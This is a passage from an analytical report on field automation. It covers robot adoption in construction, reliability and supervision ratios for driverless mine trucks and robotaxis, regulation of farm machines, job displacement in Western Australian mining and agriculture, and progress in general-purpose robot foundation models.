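On this reconstruction, 21 firms, or 68%, had at least tried a robot. A rise from 46% to 68% would be close to BuiltWorlds' figure of "nearly 45%", but no number of firms out of 31 rounds to 79%. If the 2025 sample was equally small, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve.

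A firm counts as a user if it tries one robot on one site, so we would learn little about how much work robots do even from a large random sample. Layout (45%) and scanning or documentation (35%) were the most common uses, and no other use exceeded 6%. The most widely adopted robot was Spot, a four-legged machine from Boston Dynamics that mostly walks around collecting data. If layout took 1% of the hours on a project, and the 16% of firms that use robots regularly used them for all of it, robots would do 0.16% of the group's work, assuming the firms are of similar size. BuiltWorlds puts regular use of autonomous heavy machinery at about 3%, or one firm in 31.

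### Construction was slow before the robots came

Global construction has barely become more productive in 50 years, according to *He sold his last company to Palantir* (Lazarus, 2026). The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that, in official American figures, value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970.

Some of this may be measurement error. Statisticians estimate real output by dividing spending by a price index, and buildings are hard to price consistently because they differ so much. If a house costs more because of better insulation, but the index treats the increase as inflation, the improvement doesn't show up in the output figures. An error of one percentage point a year would hide a 64% rise in productivity over 50 years.

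Economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used separate price indexes for different types of building and found that productivity had risen in some of them. Goolsbee and Syverson avoided price indexes by counting homes built per worker, and still found that productivity had stagnated or fallen. Construction's productivity record is probably better than the official figures indicate, but still poor.

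Slow tools are only part of the explanation. Vernon's *Rapid Construction Techniques* describes a competition in which workers built an ordinary timber house to code in under three hours, with no prefabrication. The build took months of planning and a team from every trade. Vernon concludes that economics, rather than technique, determines how fast houses are built. A robot that finishes a wall two days early doesn't help much if the roofers aren't due until the following week.

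### Is the technology or the industry to blame?

Contractors have good reasons to be cautious. Their margins are thin, so one failed experiment can wipe out the profit on a job. A contractor earning 3% on A$50 million of work a year would need more than five years' profit to buy a Hadrian. Liability is unclear too. A McKinsey partner told Alsever that "no one wants to be the first one when it goes south". Raffetto (2025), in *Contractors Back Robotics but Slow to Adopt on Jobsites*, also cites a lack of training and many site teams' continued reliance on email, spreadsheets and PDFs.

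Rules also slow down new methods. Sacramento's first permitted concrete-printed home took 12 days to complete, but *Concrete home printed in 12 days could set permitting precedent* (Quirke, 2026) presents the permit as a possible model for later projects, which suggests that approval is still an obstacle. In 2026 FBR had to ship a Hadrian robot back from the United States because the robot's temporary exemption from American vehicle and emissions rules was expiring.

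Monumental is a useful test of how much these obstacles matter, because its business avoids most of them. It owns the robots and bears the risk if they fail. It uses the bricks and mortar that the contractor has already specified, so regulators have nothing new to approve. Fragmentation even helps, since contractors are used to hiring specialist firms without caring how they work. Monumental has begun to grow fast, but five years after its founding it has worked on only a little over 100 homes and still needs masons. That slow start suggests that the industry is not the main problem. Monumental's chief executive told Mereu that fully autonomous homebuilding is probably "a matter of decades" away.

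Layout printers have spread further despite facing the same fragmented industry, liability and margins, probably because their task is much easier. Technical difficulty therefore seems to be the main reason robots do so few jobs on site. The industry's structure matters more once a machine works, because even a fast machine may never earn back its price if it has to move between small jobs and wait for other firms.

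### Does building in a factory avoid the problem?

Prefabrication moves part of the work into a structured environment, where machines stay put and materials come to them. It has worked in several places. Most detached houses in Sweden are assembled from factory-made timber panels or larger units, several big companies in Japan build houses in factories, and American builders routinely buy ready-made roof trusses.

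The failures have been expensive. Lazarus reports that investors put more than $1 billion into Katerra, an American start-up that tried to bring the whole supply chain into one company. It went bankrupt in 2021. In Britain, the modular housebuilder Ilke Homes collapsed in 2023, and Legal & General stopped production at its housing factory the same year.

A factory needs steady orders, but demand for housing fluctuates widely. If a factory costs $20 million a year to keep open, that adds $20,000 to each house when it makes 1,000 a year, but $50,000 when a slump cuts output to 400. A conventional builder can respond to the same slump by hiring fewer subcontractors. Katerra also took on far more than factory production, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence against prefabrication itself.

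Smaller factories might reduce the risk, because they should need fewer orders to stay busy. Reframe Systems, founded by former Amazon Robotics executives, is using $40 million of new investment to build a second automated component factory in Massachusetts (Quirke (2026), in *Former Amazon Robotics executives take on house-building*). Wessling calls its plants "microfactories".

Making building parts in factories still leaves work to do on site. Someone has to dig the foundations, bring in water and power, and join the parts together on uneven ground. The London company All3 wants a four-legged robot to do the assembly and plans to start using a fleet of them on its German projects in 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *All3 unveils Mantis, a four-legged building-site robot* (2026). So far the robot has worked only at All3's research and development sites.

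## How reliable must a field machine be before nobody has to watch it?

Most of the machines described so far, from Bedrock's excavators to the Michigan State apple robot, still need a person within reach. The labour they save depends on how many machines one person can look after, which depends on how often each one stops and how long it takes to get going again.

### Small errors add up

Compounding errors limit fruit-picking robots, and the problem gets much worse in longer jobs. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ, so a robot that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs, it would have to get 99.99% of its steps right, making a hundredth as many errors.

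Retrying can achieve the same result much more easily. If the robot detects every error and tries again once, a step fails only when both attempts fail. That happens one time in 10,000, so the robot finishes 99% of its jobs.

A retry is no use if the robot doesn't detect the error, or if it has already cut through a pipe. Let r be the share of errors that the robot can detect and undo. With unlimited retries, each step succeeds with probability

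p / (1 − r(1 − p))

If a robot performs 99% of steps correctly and detects and undoes 90% of its errors, it gets 99.9% of steps right in the end and finishes about 90% of its 100-step jobs. The other jobs fail because of the one error in ten that it can't detect or undo. A clumsy machine that detects its failures and does no harm may therefore be more useful than a precise one that occasionally breaks something.

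The steps of a real task may not fail independently. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that software agents' results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates alone can't show whether the risk falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. When Zhao asked two AI models for twice as many steps, they became less accurate on the same first steps, partly because the prompts were longer.

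Errors in the field are unlikely to be independent, since one wet road can affect a whole fleet. When errors cluster, the same average error rate means more days without trouble, but on a bad day many machines need help at once.

### How many machines can one person look after?

Engineers measure how much of the time a machine is fit to work by its availability:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

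A harvester that runs for 50 hours between failures and takes two hours to repair has an availability of 96%. If the mechanic also has to wait eight hours for a part, availability drops to 83%. Delays like this reduce availability at remote sites even when the machine is well made.

A buyer can't tell from a machine's availability whether someone has to stay nearby. A machine that stops every hour for 36 seconds and one that stops every 100 hours for an hour are both available 99% of the time. The first needs someone on hand all day, while the second needs a visit about once every four days of continuous running.

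The supervision ratio, or the number of machines per person, depends on the running time between interventions (T) and the time a person spends on each one (s):

machines per person = u × (T + s) / s

Here u is the share of a shift that the person can spend on interventions. It has to be well below 100%, because machines stop at random times and would otherwise queue for help. The table assumes 50% and compares the result with having one driver per machine.

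| Running time between interventions | Machines per person, 5 minutes each | Labour saved | Machines per person, 30 minutes each | Labour saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 50% | 0.75 | −33% |
| 1 hour | 6.5 | 85% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 10 hours | 60.5 | 98% | 10.5 | 90% |
| 100 hours | 600 | 99.8% | 100 | 99% |

If each intervention takes five minutes, a machine that runs for an hour without help already saves most of the drivers' labour. Running ten times longer between interventions saves only another 13 percentage points. But if someone has to travel to the machine, hourly stops use up most of the saving, so fixing problems remotely can matter as much as having fewer of them.

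A farm with two tractors can't use a ratio of 60. It needs someone on call either way, unless a supplier's control centre looks after many farms together. Pooling works well when stops rarely coincide. Goodall (2024) estimates in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* that about 19,000 remote operators working shifts could cover the whole United States if every car drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. The country has around 12 million vehicles on the road at any moment.

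The estimate does not hold if something stops every car at once, which would leave 147,000 vehicles waiting for help in Boston alone. Smaller surges are manageable. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models a fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis whose requests arrive 500 at a time, and finds that the fleet would still need no more operators than vehicles.

### What mines have measured

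The best safety evidence for field machines comes from haul trucks. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a review led by the University of Queensland, cites an analysis of truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia. The incident rate fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. Because this is a before-and-after comparison at one mine, other safety improvements may have contributed to the drop. But Rio Tinto also reports about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its conventional ones.

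Driverless trucks also fail in new ways. The review examined 53 incident summaries that the state regulator published between 2010 and 2021. In the most common type, with 18 cases, a person drove another vehicle into a truck's planned path. Seven of these ended in a collision. In one, the control system had opened a turning loop for the truck, but nobody had marked it on the ground or told the driver of a water cart.

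Ten more incidents involved trucks losing grip on wet roads, sometimes because a water cart had sprayed too much. A controller far from the pit can't see that a road is slippery and relies on someone there to report it.

In another case, two trucks stopped after losing their radio connection, and two workers went to move them manually. When the workers switched off their own vehicles, the protective bubbles around those vehicles disappeared. Both trucks then started moving, one as a worker entered the cab and the other as a worker was about to board. No component had malfunctioned. The failure came from how the parts and people interacted, so multiplying the parts' success rates would miss this kind of failure.

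These summaries omit the hours the trucks worked, so they don't give a failure rate. They also cover dangerous events, whereas staffing depends mostly on harmless stops. The supervision ratio is better documented. One controller described looking after 25 trucks on average, which leaves at most 2.4 minutes an hour for each. That may be near the limit with current software, since another study found that controllers went up to six hours without a break. Controllers spend much of their time on planning, radio calls and manual reports, so more reliable trucks would reduce only part of their workload.

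Bulldozers need more attention because they keep reshaping the ground they work on. In the system the review describes, one operator supervises up to four bulldozers. The operator steers the first push in each strip remotely and has to reconnect after no more than 12 passes.

### Robotaxis are safe but still need help

Robotaxis have by far the largest safety record of any unattended mobile machine. Google began testing self-driving cars on roads in 2009, and its offshoot Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix about 11 years later, in 2020.

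Waymo's cars did not pass one million miles without a driver until early 2023 (Waymo, 2023), but they had driven 271 million by June 2026. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million by early 2026. The actual figure that February was a little over 400,000. The fleet has since reached about 4,000 cars, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. Finding enough work for the cars is a separate problem. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found in the regulator's data that nearly half their miles in California carry no passenger.

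Waymo calculates that its cars have had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. The company did the analysis itself, but others can check it because it uses crash reports that Waymo must file with the federal government. The result applies to the roads where the cars drive, which Quartz (2026) describes as exclusively urban and mapped in advance.

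A machine can be this safe and still need a lot of help, because stopping to request advice is often the safest response to a confusing situation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty in February for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents answer requests from the cars but don't monitor the cars continuously.

Many of those cars are parked at any given time. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, so at an average of 20 mph, around 1,200 cars would be moving at once, or 17 per agent. If each needed help only once in 397 hours, as Goodall assumes, they would send about three requests an hour, which would keep a single agent busy only a quarter of the time. Some of the 70 agents deal with crashes and emergency services, and others must be there for busy periods. Even so, 70 is so many more than that workload requires that the cars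 probably request help much more often than Goodall assumes. Goodall took the 397-hour figure from how often Waymo's software disengaged in Californian tests in 2018, and a disengagement is not the same as a request for advice.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless-car companies it questioned refused to disclose how often people step in to help their cars. Remote help can introduce errors as well as fix them. In one case the report describes, a remote agent gave a Waymo car wrong information, and the car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

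Every new city takes preparation, including mapping the streets and testing the cars on them. Waymo had announced its expansion to Tampa by November 2025 and opened there on 1 September 2026 (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). It opened in San Diego and Denver at the same time, bringing the total to 14 cities by the count in Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Expanding within a region is much quicker. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five existing areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

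Nine months of preparation is acceptable for a city that will need taxis indefinitely, or for a mine with 20 years of ore, but many building projects would be finished before the machine was ready.

### When do the rules let a machine work alone?

The relevant international standard for mines and earthworks is ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019). It covers the machines and the hardware, software and infrastructure they depend on, and gives guidance on using them safely in a defined environment. ISO confirmed it in 2024, and it remains current. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that several guidelines, including this one, pay too little attention to how people and driverless machines work together, and their incident data support the criticism.

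California is much stricter about farm machines. Its workplace safety code requires self-propelled equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may ride elsewhere on the machine only if they stay within 10 feet of the controls and the machine goes no faster than 2 mph. According to Agri-Pulse, the state wrote the rule in the 1970s to prevent rollovers and to stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors. The state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, has said driverless machines may work only when no workers are in the danger zone, so in practice they are mostly limited to empty fields.

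The rule therefore requires one operator per machine near workers, however reliable the machine is. A tractor that runs for 100 hours without help needs as many operators as one that stops every 15 minutes, so a grower has little reason to pay for the better machine.

The rule was still in force at the end of August 2026, and the state had not formally proposed changing it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The responsible board had rejected two petitions, one of them for lack of safety studies. It then looked to a trial by the tractor maker Monarch for evidence, but Monarch has since laid off its workforce. An advisory committee last met in August 2025. A former representative of growers on the committee said that unions wanted data from California farms, which growers can't collect because the rule forbids the operation that would produce it.

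Growers can still gather some evidence in empty fields. Near Hopland, six robots treat 200 acres of vines with ultraviolet light at night, although a person in the field controls them. Such work can show how often a machine stops, but not how it behaves around a picker. The unions' caution is reasonable on this point, since the most common type of incident in the Australian mines occurred when people entered a truck's path, even though everyone on site has training and tracking equipment.

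Even without the rule, showing that farm machines are safe would take a long time. AgXeed's driverless tractors have worked a little over 120,000 hours. If nobody has been seriously hurt in that time, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one serious injury per 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. Showing that it is below one per million hours would take three million hours without a serious injury, or three years for a fleet of 1,000 tractors each working 1,000 hours a year.

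## How many workers do field machines replace?

A controller who looks after 25 driverless trucks takes the place of 25 drivers on each shift. But the mine also needs people to maintain the sensors, run the radio network and keep the digital map current, and it may later dig more ore or less. The accounting is

change in jobs = −operators removed + support staff added ± jobs from changed output

The first two terms give the displacement. The third often has nothing to do with the machine.

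Suppose a mine employs 1,000 people, digs 20 million tonnes a year and runs 40 trucks. By Caterpillar's figures, the trucks need 180 people if they have drivers and 32 if they are driverless, so the mine could produce the same ore with 852 people. Jobs per million tonnes would fall from 50 to about 43. If the mine then raised output by 20% and its staff grew in proportion, it would employ 1,022 people. With any output growth above about 17%, total employment would rise and the displacement would not show in the headcount.

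### Western Australia's iron ore mines

Rio Tinto shed about 200 jobs at two of its 16 Pilbara mines when it retrofitted their trucks, according to the OECD's *How can automation contribute to energy efficiency and reduced environmental impact* (2018). The company expected to lose 500 jobs across all 16 mines, or about 4% of its workforce in the region.

Those figures come from early in the rollout. In 2017 about 20% of the company's nearly 400 trucks were driverless, and it planned to reach 30%. At Caterpillar's ratio, 120 driverless trucks would replace about 440 workers, which is close to the 500 expected. The driverless share has since passed 90%. If the fleet is still about the same size, driverless trucks now replace about 1,330 workers, or 11% of the 12,500 that the OECD's percentage implies.

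Most people at a mine don't drive trucks. Roy Hill had 3,799 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Western Australia Iron Ore Profile* (2026). Converting its 78 trucks to driverless operation would eliminate about 290 jobs, or 8% of the workforce. The OECD cites an estimate that fully autonomous equipment would eliminate 30 to 40% of jobs at an open-pit iron ore mine, but that would require automating much more than haulage.

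The statewide figures show no fall in employment. The table combines one job count from the Chamber of Minerals and Energy of Western Australia, an industry body, two job counts from the state's mines department, and the state's ore sales.

| Year | On-site iron ore jobs (full-time equivalent) | Ore sold (million tonnes) | Jobs per million tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018–19 | 45,260 | 794 | 57 |
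| 2024–25 | 65,496 | 864 | 76 |
| 2025–26 | 67,678 | 895 (forecast) | 76 |

Employment rose by half while sales rose by 13%, so jobs per tonne went up by a third in the years when driverless trucks took over most of Rio Tinto's haulage.

A change in counting may explain some of this. AusIMM's *The importance of iron ore to Western Australia’s economy* puts iron ore employment at 53,221 in 2017, so either the industry lost 8,000 jobs soon afterwards or the two counts cover different people. Even starting from 53,221 jobs and the same tonnage, jobs per million tonnes would have risen from 67 to 76.

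The official series counts hours worked on site, according to the Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration's *Western Australian Mineral and Petroleum Statistics Digest 2024–25* (2026). It excludes administrative staff elsewhere and probably the control rooms in Perth. If so, a driver who moves to one of those rooms would look like a lost job, so this omission can't explain the increase.

Construction probably explains more of it. As ore bodies run out, Rio Tinto is developing replacement mines with a combined capacity of about 130 million tonnes a year, well over a third of what it ships from the state. The people who build a mine are included in the job count before it produces anything, and a mine that replaces a closing one adds little output. The Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration's *Economic indicators* (2026) attributes the latest rise in iron ore jobs to new projects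 and expansions.

Driverless trucks have had too small an effect to show up against all this. GlobalData counted 1,024 of them in Australia in July 2025, which at Caterpillar's ratio means about 3,800 fewer jobs. If all of them worked in Western Australia's iron ore mines, employment there would be about 5% lower than without them. For comparison, the state's nickel industry lost more than 5,700 jobs in 2024–25 alone, after Indonesian supply pushed prices down and owners suspended their mines.

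Automation also explains little of the growth in output. Demand from China drove most of the industry's expansion, although cheaper haulage may have helped Australian mines keep their share of the market. To isolate the effect of the trucks, researchers would have to compare labour hours per tonne of rock at converted and unconverted mines over the same years, counting contractors and the staff in Perth.

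### Where does the forecast of a 10% fall come from?

Evans credits AUSMASA, the skills body for Australia's mining and automotive industries, with a projection that the number of truck drivers will fall by more than 10% by 2028, along with welders and flame cutters. Almost the same sentence appears in Cisco's *How will the demand for mining workers evolve over the next decade*, which matches a study that Oxford Economics modelled for Cisco in 2019, so the projection is probably seven years old. AUSMASA wrote in a 2023 workforce plan that automation would displace or alter drivers' jobs, but it gave no such percentage in its discussion of automation. In its 2024 plan, AUSMASA expected mining to gain 31,000 workers over the following decade, according to HVIA's *72,000 New Workers Required For Auto, Mining*.

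The full study, Cisco's *Technology and the Future of Australian Jobs* (2019), uses much the same accounting as above. It projects that technology will displace 10.7% of Australian mining jobs between 2018 and 2028, while cheaper goods and higher incomes will create enough demand to add back 7.5%. The net loss is about 6,000 jobs, or 3%. Record employment in Western Australia doesn't refute this projection, because the model isolates the effect of technology and leaves out booms in gold or iron ore, but it doesn't confirm it either. The displacement figure is a model estimate rather than a count of drivers who have lost work.

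### What happened to the drivers

Companies describe retraining programmes in detail but seem to have published no figures on where their former drivers went. At Newmont's Boddington gold mine, many former drivers and drill operators now supervise machines from a control room, but Evans reports that the company acknowledged some employees left rather than retrain. The mine's general manager told the ABC that far fewer people now go into the pit.

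Rio Tinto's driverless trains, which started running in 2018, followed a similar pattern. An engineer on the project said the idea was that nobody would lose their job, according to National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. The workforce was ageing and some drivers moved on. By the end, the company was trying to keep enough drivers to shunt trains and recover stopped ones.

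Some retraining budgets were small, and some of the money went to people other than displaced workers. Rio Tinto pledged A$2 million for new courses in 2017, or A$4,000 for each of the 500 jobs it expected to lose, but the courses were also for new workers. BHP spent about A$300 million on two training centres, which take people with no mining experience as well as existing staff.

Claims that automation creates jobs also need checking. Thomas writes in *Automation and FIFO* that robots in the laboratories and warehouse at Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine reportedly created 600 permanent jobs. But in 2018, before the mine (then called Koodaideri) was built, the OECD gave the same number for its entire operating workforce, so the jobs almost certainly came from opening the mine. An earlier University of Queensland study, described in iTnews' *Mining automation requires skills rethink*, concluded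 that new technology jobs were unlikely to replace those lost on site.

Drivers who leave mining have other options, at least for now. In *Truck drivers and automation*, Bratanova, Mason and colleagues (2025) identified 17 occupations that use skills similar to those of Australian road drivers. The best options were driving buses and operating earthmoving machines, which had comparable pay and growing employment. Mine drivers could probably move into the same jobs, but Bedrock's excavators can work with no one in the cab, so earthmoving may not last them a whole career.

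The location of the jobs matters as well as the number. When a job moves to a control room in Perth, the wages no longer support shops or families near the mine. Many of those wages already went elsewhere. Thomas reports that the Pilbara had about 13,400 fly-in fly-out mine workers in 2023, five times as many as in 2011.

Aboriginal people who live near the mines have more to lose, since truck driving is one of the better-paid local jobs that doesn't require a degree or a trade. The Centre for Social Responsibility in Mining's *Indigenous Employment Futures in an Automated Mining Industry* predicts that the major companies are most likely to cause Indigenous job losses, because they are leading the change in technology and have the most extensive agreements with Indigenous groups. It is unclear how many Indigenous drivers have lost work.

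IISD's *As Mines Become More Automated, What Happens to the Social Licence* uses purchasing data from two mining companies to estimate automation's wider effect on host economies. It assumes that automation cuts a mine's workforce by 30, 50 or 70%. In the rich country it studied, the mine's contribution to the national economy through wages, local purchases and the spending they support would fall by 8.5 to 19%. Driverless trucks alone remove perhaps a tenth of the workforce, so the loss would be around 3% if the effect is proportional.

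### Milking robots, tomato harvesters and bricks

Milking robots can cut the time a dairy farm spends on milking by much more than they cut its hired workforce. Christine Tse and colleagues surveyed 217 Canadian farms that had installed the robots, and published the results in 2018. Time spent on milking fell 62%, from 5.2 hours a day to 2.0, while the average number of hired workers fell only 20%, from 2.5 to 2.0. Someone still had to feed the cows, treat the sick ones and fetch those that wouldn't walk to the robot, and some of the time saved went to the farmers' own families, who aren't counted as hired workers. The figures are farmers' own estimates, with no comparison group, but the gap between the two percentages is too wide for faulty memory to explain.

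Processing tomatoes in California, the kind that become ketchup, are a more extreme case. The agricultural economist Philip Martin estimates that about 45,000 workers picked 2.2 million tons by hand in 1960. By 2000, he estimates, about 5,000 workers harvested 11 million tons, mostly by sorting fruit on the machines.

| | 1960 | 2000 at 1960 output | 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomatoes (million tons) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 11 |
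| Harvest workers | 45,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The middle column is hypothetical and separates the effect of displacement from that of output growth. Mechanization eliminated about 44,000 jobs, and fivefold growth in output brought back only 4,000. To keep all 45,000 workers, California would have had to grow about 99 million tons of tomatoes. Breeders had developed a tougher tomato that ripened all at once, so the crop suited machine harvesting far better than apples do. In the apple-robot budget, harvest hours fall by only a little over half.

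Construction has no comparable measurement, but the bricklaying robot SAM allows a rough estimate for one task. If two masons working by hand also need a labourer, SAM's crew of three cuts the labour per brick by a half to two-thirds on walls that suit the robot. Cisco forecast that technology would eliminate a net 73,200 Australian construction jobs by 2028, or 8.4% of the industry's workforce, but its model was built around drones, software and wearable devices. In Western Australia, construction employment rose by 1.7% in the year to February 2026, according to Jobs and Skills Australia's *Industry profile* (2026), but robots are too rare on sites there or anywhere else to have affected such a figure.

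### Do machines fill vacancies or take jobs?

Companies that sell or use field machines often say the machines fill jobs nobody wants. Australia does have labour shortages. Infrastructure Australia's *2025 Infrastructure Market Capacity Report* (2025) projects that infrastructure projects could be short of 300,000 workers by 2027. The country's median road truck driver is 48 years old.

A lack of redundancies doesn't prove the claim, though. Between 2017 and 2026, Rio Tinto increased its driverless trucks from about 80 to about 360, which at Caterpillar's ratio replaced just over 1,000 driving jobs, or 115 a year. If only 5% of its 12,500 workers left each year, it would have 625 vacancies to fill. The company could therefore have removed all those driving jobs without dismissing anybody, by hiring fewer people. The loss would then fall on people who would have applied for those jobs, and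 no company counts them in its figures.

The timing of investment also suggests that a labor shortage wasn't the only reason for automating. The OECD found that the fall in mineral prices had accelerated mining companies' investment in new technology. Workers are usually easier to find in a slump, so the companies were probably trying to cut costs at least as much as to fill vacancies.

The best test comes from the bracero programme, which let American growers hire Mexican workers on temporary contracts until the end of 1964. Braceros made up about four-fifths of California's tomato pickers in 1960. The government ended the programme partly to raise the wages of American farmworkers. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel later compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had hired few or none. They found no sign that domestic farmworkers' wages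 or employment rose faster in the states that lost the most braceros.

Growers had adjusted in other ways. Engineers at the University of California already had a working tomato harvester, and within about five years machines picked nearly all of the state's processing tomatoes. Crops such as asparagus and strawberries had no good machine, and their production fell in the affected states. The tomato harvester filled vacancies, since the braceros had left before it spread, but it also kept those jobs from coming back, for Mexicans or Americans. A labour shortage can speed up the adoption of a machine that is nearly ready, but it has little effect when no machine works well enough, as in most building trades.

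### Wages and the decision to automate

"Shortage" usually means a shortage at the wage on offer. An employer who can't find drivers can pay more, move the work, produce less or buy a machine, which becomes more attractive as wages rise. The trade-press estimate of $2.5 million in extra cost for each driverless truck comes to $250,000 a year over ten years, without interest. Each truck saves 3.7 jobs, so labour savings alone cover the extra cost once each worker costs the mine more than about $68,000 a year. Longer running hours and cheaper systems like China's lower that threshold.

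A worker at a remote site costs more than their wage. Rio Tinto provides 3.5 million nights of accommodation a year for its fly-in workers in Western Australia, with kitchens, laundries and gyms, and it avoids most of this cost when a job is moved to Perth or cut.

Immigration policy affects the same calculation. Admitting more guest workers holds down the cost of hand labour and weakens the case for a machine, while a higher legal minimum wage for them strengthens it. For the apple robot, a 25% rise in wages more than doubled the break-even price. But to justify buying a machine, a grower has to expect high wages to last for most of its life. If a visa rule could change after the next election, growers have a reason to wait, and engineers have less reason to start on a machine that may take ten years to develop.

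## Are general-purpose robots shortening the lag?

An engineer may spend ten years on a machine for one crop, and a grower can then use it for only a few weeks a year. A general-purpose robot could ease both problems, because one development effort would serve many jobs and the same machine could prune in winter and pick in autumn. Such robots now exist, but so far they have mostly worked in laboratories, homes and factories.

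### How a robot foundation model works

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, uses one neural network to plan a task and another to turn the plan into movement commands (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*, 2026). The planner is a language model that can also interpret images, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it can plan tasks lasting several minutes. In the previous version, the planner gave the other network an instruction in ordinary language for each step and estimated how well the task was going (Google DeepMind, 2025).

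The network that produces the movements is called a vision-language-action model. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the bracket", and outputs numbers that control how the joints and fingers move. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from pictures and text, so it can recognise a bracket, and then train it on recorded movements.

Many of the recordings come from teleoperation. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the household challenges that Physical Intelligence attempted says each task takes hundreds of demonstrations for the model to imitate. Rivière and Denain put the recordings for most of those challenges at under nine hours per challenge.

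A large network is too slow to choose each small joint adjustment separately, so it outputs a short sequence of movements at once. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, produced 50 movements at a time, about a second's worth on its faster robots. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, then takes new images, which the network uses to compute the next one. Longer sequences give the network more time to compute but make the robot slower to react if something slips.

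A robot that only imitates people also gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which they score the robot's own attempts at a task and adjust the model to make successful movements more likely. A person can also take over when the robot is about to fail, to show it how to recover. This practice is more productive when the robot starts from imitation rather than random movements, because it already succeeds some of the time. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that such practice had more than doubled the work done per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

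General training seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with single-task models in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. According to Rivière and Denain, the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task. But it had first received extra training for those tasks, and the best results on hard tasks still depend on this. General training gives developers a much better starting point for each new job, but they usually still have to train the robot for that job rather than only tell it what to do.

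### DeepMind's results and the Mercedes test

Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's own success rates for July. Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, picked things up from a table 68% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time. With more dexterous hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%, probably because the bulb has to line up with the thread first. It tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time.

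In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced an improved model. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported that success rates had risen by 30 to 100%, depending on the type of task, and speed by 20 to 30%. These are relative gains, so a 100% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 80%. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) gives some of the underlying figures. Success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, at taking down a hanging mug from 29% to 75%, and at brushing rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

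This progress is fast, but the robots are still far from commercial reliability. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that commercial warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. The new model cut failures on the mug task from 71% to 25%, a factor of 2.8. Getting from 25% to 0.1% would take about five more improvements of that size. The DeepMind results don't show how long each improvement takes, because they aren't comparable over time. The July model succeeded 32% of the time on a dustpan task, while the November baseline scored zero on one, so the robots or the tasks must have been different.

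The most realistic test took place at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 robots took loose metal brackets from a bin and sorted them into containers for the production line. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The project is still a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the line speed, according to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). If the robots succeeded in 48 of 50 trials, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from 86% to over 99%.

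The meaning of the success rate also depends on whether it counts single brackets or whole containers of ten. If it counts brackets, the robot would fill a container correctly only 66% of the time. If it counts containers, the robot handled each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time.

Suppose the 96% success rate is per bracket, each bracket takes 20 seconds, and every failure needs a person. The robot would then run for a little over eight minutes, on average, between interventions. A supervisor who can spend half of each shift on interventions could look after eight or nine robots if each intervention takes 30 seconds, but only one if each takes five minutes. A 96% success rate could therefore save a lot of labour or almost none, depending on how long failures take to fix.

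Preparation time may matter more than the success rate. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had improved the robots' performance considerably, and that performance fell only slightly when they moved to the real production line. By comparison, a mine needs about 12 months to bring driverless trucks up to full use. If robots could learn a new job in weeks, they might be worth using on a building project that lasts only a summer. But preparation also includes installing the robot and showing that it is safe.

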